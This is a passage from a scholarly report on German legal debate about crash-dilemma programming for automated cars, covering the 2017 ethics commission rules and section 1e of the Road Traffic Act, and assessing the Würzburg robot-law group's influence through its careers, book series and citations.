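The Constance criminal lawyer Liane Wörner rejects both solutions in *Der Weichensteller 4.0* (2019). She calls the programmer the "switchman 4.0" and holds that duties to refrain do not collide even when someone is programming a car. She says permitted risk applies to automated driving but does not resolve the dilemma. The programmer cannot rely on an excuse either, because he does not have to decide in an emergency. On this view, the car in the example stays in its lane.

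Wörner identifies Thomas Weigend as the main recent defender of colliding duties and Hilgendorf as the main defender of permitted risk. She says that anyone who dislikes her result should reopen the underlying theoretical questions, not just adjust the doctrine. That is a fair challenge to Schuster, who wants a new result while keeping the traditional principles. But his point that the programmer acts either way had already been in print for two years, and it is the strongest objection to comparing the programmer with the switchman. The reply must be that a programmer can always decline to write the software, but this protects the bystander only by making the whole product legally doubtful.

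Wörner also considers it unjustifiable to program a car to favour its own passengers. Schuster had said that manufacturers would want some such preference, because nobody would buy a car that sacrificed its occupants. Surveys that von Ungern-Sternberg cites support him about buyers, since people generally approve of cars that put others first but would rather buy one that puts its passengers first. She replies that pedestrians have the same right to life as customers.

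### From certain deaths to probabilities

Von Ungern-Sternberg, a law professor in Trier, points out that real crash algorithms work with probabilities, not certain outcomes. She gives the example of a pedestrian on the pavement who has an 85 per cent chance of injury and a 55 per cent chance of death if the car turns towards him.

Suppose these figures apply to the bystander, and each of the two pedestrians has a 20 per cent chance of dying if the car stays in its lane. The expected number of deaths is then 2 × 0.20 = 0.40 if the car stays and 0.55 if it swerves, so even a program that only minimises expected deaths would keep the car in its lane. If each pedestrian's risk is 40 per cent, the expected number of deaths from staying rises to 0.80, and the same program would make the car swerve.

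Probabilities also make a strict ban on endangering bystanders harder to defend. Almost every evasive manoeuvre endangers somebody, so a car under such a ban could hardly evade anything. Hilgendorf would consider the likelihood of injury even when there are lives at risk on both sides, since section 34 refers to the degree of danger. He would rather put one or two people in slight danger than kill someone almost certainly, so the car could swerve if the two pedestrians were almost certain to die and the bystander faced only a slight risk. However, he doubted that anyone would soon be able to calculate exact probabilities in a real accident, and expected rough comparisons at best.

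Minimising harm can also penalise people for being careful. If a car must hit one of two cyclists, the one wearing a helmet is more likely to survive, but programming cars to hit her would give cyclists a reason not to wear helmets. Hilgendorf would still forbid a manoeuvre that was almost certain to kill the unprotected cyclist. In other cases, he suggests, the software could ignore the helmets and choose whichever path makes a collision less likely.

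Von Ungern-Sternberg argues that deciding in advance whom a car will hit does not in itself violate human dignity. The law already distributes risks of death when it sets the criteria for allocating donor organs or allows the police to shoot a hostage-taker. But in her view the criteria must respect everyone's equal right to life. A program may not spare a child because an older pedestrian has fewer years left to live, just as the law may not give an 88-year-old's vote less weight than an 18-year-old's.

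Von Ungern-Sternberg allows software to consider age and sex when forecasting injuries. According to a study she quotes, a woman is 28 per cent more likely to die than a man of similar age in a comparable crash, and a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. Ignoring these differences would make the forecasts less accurate, to the disadvantage of women and older people. A car that takes them into account will steer towards men and young people more often. She accepts this as justified statistical discrimination because the aim is to prevent deaths, not to rank people.

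### The official rules

The federal transport ministry's ethics commission, of which Hilgendorf was a member, published twenty rules in June 2017. Under Rule 8, a driver who acts unlawfully in an emergency may not be to blame, but programmers cannot simply turn that judgment into a general instruction for machines. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age or sex, as well as offsetting victims against each other. Programming to reduce the number of injuries in general may still be justifiable under Rule 9, but those who take part in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

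This is close to Hilgendorf's position, since it combines a general aim of reducing harm with protection for uninvolved people. It also has the same difficulty, because a program that reduces the number of victims must at some point compare the numbers on each side, and the rule does not define when that comparison becomes offsetting victims against each other.

Parliament turned part of this into law in 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires vehicles with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. This rules out Schuster's suggestion that Germany might want to give children a preferred position. It is less clear whether the law also rules out using age and sex to predict injuries, as von Ungern-Sternberg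 proposed in 2019.

Section 1e does not settle whether the car in the example should swerve, because the number of people in the road is not a personal characteristic. A manufacturer could comply by programming the car to stay in its lane or, on the wording alone, to swerve. Compliance would help to show that the manufacturer had taken care, but the section is a technical requirement and provides no defence to a homicide charge. Beck wanted to take this choice away from programmers, and Parliament has done so only in part.

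A court could also consider what happened before the dilemma arose. If it applied Baran Kızılırmak's general rules on negligence to the example, it would ask why the car came so close to two people before it reacted. If a better sensor would have prevented this, the manufacturer might be liable whichever way the car then went. Many apparent dilemmas would probably turn out to be ordinary design failures. In the few others, the manufacturer could plead permitted risk, but a prosecutor could still raise Joerden's objection that whoever programs a fatal swerve foresees the death and accepts it.

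## How far the Würzburg work has spread

Liane Wörner named Hilgendorf as the main defender of permitted risk in the dilemma debate, so critics outside Würzburg clearly take notice of what its lawyers write. How much the group has influenced robot law is harder to say. Most of the evidence, with the dilemma debate as the main exception, fits best with the view that it was one early group among several and that German lawyers would have discussed much the same questions without it. The stronger view is that the group shaped the subject in German because Hilgendorf's students started early, some became professors, and they published the books that everyone else had to consult.

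The group started early, but others had started before it. Beck published an article on basic legal questions of robotics in 2009, a year before the centre opened. By then Robert John had written a book on liability for AI (2007), Gunther Teubner an article on electronic agents and great apes (2006), and Jürgen Taeger a book on liability for faulty computer programs (1995). Schwartz (2025) lists all four works in *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge*, an Oldenburg dissertation, supervised by Taeger, on civil liability for self-driving cars.

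### University posts

Beck has held a chair in criminal law, criminal procedure, comparative criminal law and legal philosophy in Hanover since 2013. The chair's title does not mention technology. According to *Susanne Beck*, a short biography from the Karlsruhe art and media centre ZKM, she turned down an offer from Frankfurt. She also belongs to the working group on IT security, privacy, law and ethics in Platform Learning Systems, a German network of AI experts.

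Valerius was working in Bayreuth when he signed the preface to the centre's anniversary volume in autumn 2020. He now holds a chair in Passau for artificial intelligence in criminal law, which is the closest the subject has come to official recognition. He has mostly written about other subjects. Of the first 58 articles listed in Valerius (2025), *Verzeichnis der wissenschaftlichen Veröffentlichungen*, which date from 2003 to 2023, only three have titles about automated driving, AI or legal technology. Many of the others deal with internet crime, medicine, or culture and religion. The chair shows that Passau considered AI important enough for a professorship in criminal law, but not that Passau got the idea from Würzburg.

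Kusche has been a junior professor in Mannheim since February 2023 and passed his interim evaluation in July 2025. His CV, *Jun.-Prof. Dr. Carsten Kusche*, lists his chapter on sanctions under the EU's AI Act in a 2025 handbook that Hilgendorf co-edited. In 2023 he published an article on colliding duties, the doctrine that Schuster and Beck would extend to programmers, but his example was a doctor who has to choose between patients.

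None of the three wrote a doctoral thesis on robots. This suggests that a thesis on robot law leads to a career outside the university, and two other careers seem to fit that pattern. Ulrich Honecker, who wrote about carmakers' liability, has been a judge since June 2021, according to the University of Würzburg's *Dr. Ulrich Honeker*, which spells his name without the "c". Feldle left the centre in early 2020 and finished his legal clerkship at the Würzburg Regional Court that September.

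The clerkship is weak evidence, however, because German lawyers need it to qualify fully, and Beck and Kusche did one too. Most Germans with a doctorate in law never become professors. The centre's list of doctorates has sixteen people besides Beck, and two of them are too few to show that its robot lawyers were any different.

Timing explains part of the pattern, since Beck and Valerius had finished their theses before the centre existed. It does not explain everything, because Kusche defended his thesis the year after Feldle published his and had a professorship a little over three years later.

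The future professors also kept writing with Hilgendorf and with each other. Hilgendorf and Valerius's textbook on computer and internet crime is in its third edition, with Kusche as a co-author. Beck and Valerius started a casebook on economic crime in 2009, which Kusche later took over with Felix Ruppert. Such books probably reach far more students than a dissertation does, but they teach general criminal law and internet crime, so they provide little evidence of who influenced robot law.

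### The book series

Hilgendorf and Beck edit the series *Robotik und Recht* ("Robotics and Law") for the publisher Nomos. Beck edited the first volume, on robots, AI and cyborgs, in 2012, and the anniversary volume, number 20, followed in 2020. In its preface, Beck and colleagues say that the series contains numerous important dissertations as well as conference volumes, many of them from conferences that the centre initiated and organised.

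A long series like this shows that the centre is productive and that Nomos is willing to publish its work. But the people who select the books also supervised some of them or wrote parts of them, so the length of the series is not evidence that anyone else considers the work important.

The series is open to outsiders. Sabine Gless and Kurt Seelmann, who taught in Basel, published their collection on intelligent agents and the law in the series in 2016. Some of the group's own work appeared elsewhere, including Jan-Philipp Günther's dissertation, which came out with a publisher in Munich.

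Use by outsiders is better evidence of the Würzburg work's spread than its length. Schwartz lists fifteen chapters from collections that Hilgendorf or his former staff edited, ten of them by people other than Hilgendorf and Beck. He lists another three from Gless and Seelmann's book. Gerald Spindler, a leading civil lawyer in this field who did not come from Würzburg, wrote two of the fifteen. The group therefore served German robot law by organising conferences and publishing the results, whether or not the contributors agreed with it.

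Counting editors' names would exaggerate Beck's part in spreading the Würzburg work. Schwartz names both her and Hilgendorf as editors of the 2017 collection on autonomous systems, but Valerius, who wrote a chapter for it, names only Hilgendorf. Beck is an editor of the series in which it appeared.

### Who wrote for the anniversary volume

The 2020 volume has 33 chapters and a greeting from Istanbul. Nine of the seventeen people on the centre's list of doctorates wrote eight of the chapters. Beck, Feldle, Haagen, Haustein, Löffler, Vogel and Woltmann each wrote one, and Lohmann and Schömig wrote one together. Kusche's and Valerius's contributions bring the total to ten, just under a third of the chapters.

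Several of these chapters develop themes from the dissertations. Christian Haagen wrote about limiting liability for technically unavoidable risks, and Severin Löffler about whether people may lawfully fend off drones above their homes. Feldle had moved from the criminal law of dilemmas to civil liability, and wrote about hacker attacks, the safety people may expect from an automated car, and what drivers may do while it drives itself.

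The three editors, all now professors, chose other subjects. Beck wrote about social bots and purchased followers as a form of fraud, Kusche about fake news, and Valerius about sick notes ordered online. People who had not been Hilgendorf's students wrote most of the general chapters on robots and criminal law. Besides Joerden and Schuster, they included Maria Kaiafa-Gbandi, who asked whether AI requires a new model of liability, and Wolfgang Mitsch, who wrote about robots and self-defence.

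This is only one book, and contributors to a celebratory volume usually choose their own topics. Beck had published on negligence and the dilemma three years earlier. Still, if the former students had dominated the central questions of robot law by 2020, the centre's own anniversary volume would probably show more sign of it. The absence of Günther, Lutz and Honecker, among others, is weaker evidence, since people decline invitations for many reasons.

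### Committees and contacts abroad

Hilgendorf has had more direct access to lawmakers than his students. He sat on the German ethics commission and in 2018 joined the EU's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act resembles one of the German commission's rules, but the commission had fourteen members, and one cannot tell from the resemblance who argued for what. Two other members, Armin Grunwald and Dirk Heckmann, also wrote for the anniversary volume, so the centre was at least well connected.

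The Würzburg group also has many contacts abroad. Speakers came to its 2019 conference from Brazil, China, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Taiwan and Turkey. Hilgendorf and Valerius's general textbook on criminal law has appeared in Spanish in Buenos Aires and in Portuguese in São Paulo. Foreign doctoral students such as Baran Kızılırmak are another link, though students do not always adopt their supervisor's views, and Kızılırmak objects to the offence Hilgendorf has proposed. These contacts reflect Hilgendorf's reputation as a criminal lawyer, but they are not evidence of influence on German-language robot law, which is the subject of this report.

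### Citations outside Würzburg

Feldle's dissertation won first prize from the Münchner Fachanwaltstag IT-Recht, an association for specialist IT lawyers, according to the University of Würzburg's *Dr. Jochen Feldle*. Unlike publication in the series, the prize is praise from people who neither supervised nor edited the book. But they are practising lawyers, and the prize doesn't show whether they would program a car as he recommends.

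Citations by academics from other universities are another measure of how far the Würzburg work has spread. Schwartz's dissertation is a suitable one to check because he trained elsewhere and it covers carmakers' liability, dilemmas and the electronic person. Its bibliography includes twenty works by Hilgendorf and people on the centre's list of doctorates.

| Author | Works listed by Schwartz | Subjects, judging by the titles |
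|---|---|---|
| Eric Hilgendorf | 7 | Whether robots can be guilty; autonomous machines; dilemmas; responsibility, traffic law and consumer policy for automated cars |
| Susanne Beck | 3 | Basic questions of robotics; the electronic person; dilemmas and negligence |
| Lennart Lutz | 3 | Legal position of remotely operated and autonomous vehicles; liability |
| Jan-Philipp Günther | 2 | Robots with bodies; legal responsibility for robots |
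| Tino Haupt | 2 | The German law on autonomous driving and the regulation under it |
| Jochen Feldle | 1 | Emergency algorithms |
| Christian Haagen | 1 | Responsibility for AI |
| Paul Vogel | 1 | Reconstructing accidents caused by automated vehicles |

Schwartz does not list Valerius, although his chapter on duties of care appeared in a collection from which Schwartz lists four other chapters. Honecker is also missing, although carmakers' civil liability is half of his subject.

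The group is one of several contributors on Schwartz's subject, with twenty of the roughly 360 works in his bibliography. Gerhard Wagner, a civil lawyer, has as many entries as Hilgendorf, seven, not counting one that Schwartz lists twice. Spindler also has seven, and Hans Steege, who writes about AI and traffic law, has ten. None of the three is on the centre's list. Since Schwartz writes about civil liability, one would expect him to rely more on civil lawyers than on a group led by a criminal lawyer.

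The Würzburg group is more prominent in the debate over dilemmas, meaning life-and-death emergencies in automated driving. Someone who writes about them in German can hardly avoid the group's work. Schwartz lists fourteen German-language legal works whose titles deal with the subject. Hilgendorf, Beck and Feldle wrote four of them, and two more, by Joerden and Schuster, appeared in Hilgendorf's 2017 collection. Armin Engländer and Philipp Weber, who were outside the group, both published on dilemmas in 2016. The subject is also a small part of the law of self-driving cars, and Schwartz gives it about 25 of some 390 pages.

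An author may list a work in a bibliography without following it or even knowing it. German dissertations are expected to cover the literature thoroughly, and a footnote may cite Beck for her conclusion, for a definition or as an example of a mistake. Schwartz also lists Wörner and Weigend, but he cannot be following both on the dilemma because they disagree about it.

Schäffner's *Unfallalgorithmen* (2024), a Munich philosophy dissertation on the same dilemmas, lists the ethics commission's report and five works by Hilgendorf in its bibliography, but nothing by Susanne Beck, Feldle or Günther. This is partly because Schäffner writes expressly as an ethicist and mentions legal perspectives only occasionally. Feldle's book, however, is about the same algorithms, so its absence suggests that it has not spread far beyond law.

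Schäffner may have come across Hilgendorf's work because he published in places that non-lawyers read, including a handbook of machine ethics and a magazine for electronics engineers. The magazine article, on the commission's results, is called "Dilemma-Problem gelöst" ("Dilemma problem solved"). Schäffner cites it without agreeing on this point. She starts from the premise that these dilemmas have no simple, unambiguous solution and can only be decided, and then treats them as a question of how to distribute risk.

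Shared vocabulary might be better evidence of adoption, since a new term can change how people describe a problem. Feldle called his 2018 book *Notstandsalgorithmen* ("Emergency Algorithms"), and Christoph Wolf used the word in the title of an article in a leading criminal law journal two years later. Wolf could have arrived at the word without Feldle, though, because Schuster had already used it in a title in 2017 and *Notstand* is the German legal term for necessity. Schäffner prefers *Unfallalgorithmen* ("accident algorithms").

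Similar ideas can also arise separately. Ibold's habilitation thesis, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Strafrecht* (2024), deals with criminal responsibility for AI products. She discusses the "problem of many hands", which resembles Beck's theme of responsibility shared among too many people. She also asks whether there should be a general offence of creating danger with AI products, a question close to Hilgendorf's proposal. Yet the phrase "many hands" comes from older debates about responsibility in large organisations, and anyone who studies criminal product liability will eventually ask whether the law should punish people for creating a danger before anyone is injured. Ibold studied in Bayreuth and took her doctorate in Munich, where Frank Saliger supervised her habilitation.

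Schwartz, Schäffner and Ibold are only three authors, and all published with Nomos or one of its imprints, though not in Hilgendorf and Beck's series, so their books are not a representative sample of German scholarship. The books do show that people who did not train in Würzburg now write long works on the group's main subjects, and that Hilgendorf's own writing has spread further than his students'.
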